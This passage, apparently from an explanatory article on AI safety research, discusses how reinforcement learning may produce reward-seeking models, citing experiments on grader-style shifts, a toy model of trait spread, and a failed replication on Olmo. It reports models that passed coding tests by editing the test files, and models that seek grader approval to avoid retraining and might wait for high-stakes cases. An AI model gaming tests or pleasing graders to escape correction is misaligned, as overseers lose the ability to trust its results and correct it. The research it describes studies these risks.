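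A reward-seeking model is closer to what the debate theorems assume, which is agents that care about winning. Problems arise when no judge is present or the judge is easy to fool. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding retraining. Only the second type has an obvious reason to wait for a high-stakes case, and the method can't distinguish the two types.

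Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to adopt the style its grader prefers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. In one experiment, the original version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, while the cheating version shifted by 86 points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points in the original version to 15 in the cheating version.

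The trend over time comes from a single training run of one model family, and the tasks were mostly short programming exercises. The snapshots also differ from the released o3, which had safety training. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a result of zero for a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work.

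### Which traits spread in training

We can't tell from one snapshot's behaviour whether models from other developers will share it. To predict that, we need to know which features of training favour reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which some of an AI's attempts at a task involve reasoning about the grader and the rest rely on skills specific to the task. If the first kind earns more reward, training makes it more common. In the simplest case, the odds of grader reasoning grow by a constant factor at each training step. If it starts in one attempt in a thousand and its odds grow by 10% per step, it would reach half of all attempts after 73 steps.

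But the task-specific skills improve too, and once they earn as much reward, grader reasoning stops spreading. How far it spreads before then depends partly on how varied the training is, because reasoning about the grader can help on every task, whereas a trick for one kind of spreadsheet is of little use elsewhere. Suppose a model trains on 100 tasks at once, and each step on one task passes on 1% of its effect to each of the others. Grader reasoning then grows nearly twice as fast and reaches half of all attempts after 37 steps. In the toy model, even a very rare tendency to reason about the grader can become dominant if the training is varied enough, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills.

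The post calls some of its assumptions strong and unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that each attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at the task itself doesn't help the attempts that reason about the grader. It presents the effect of variety as a hypothesis to test.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes such arguments more formal. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training procedures. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

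If that is right, models bought from different companies may not fail independently. The companies use different data and graders, but they all train on a wide range of tasks with automated scoring, so the same pressure acts on all their models. That pressure could also favour good traits. In one experiment, reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations improved results on over 80% of more than 50 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour.

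Reward-seeking also doesn't appear in every model trained this way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment by Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not replicate. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs. A designer who wants a panel whose members don't all depend on the same grader would have to find out which explanation is right and run such a test on every candidate.
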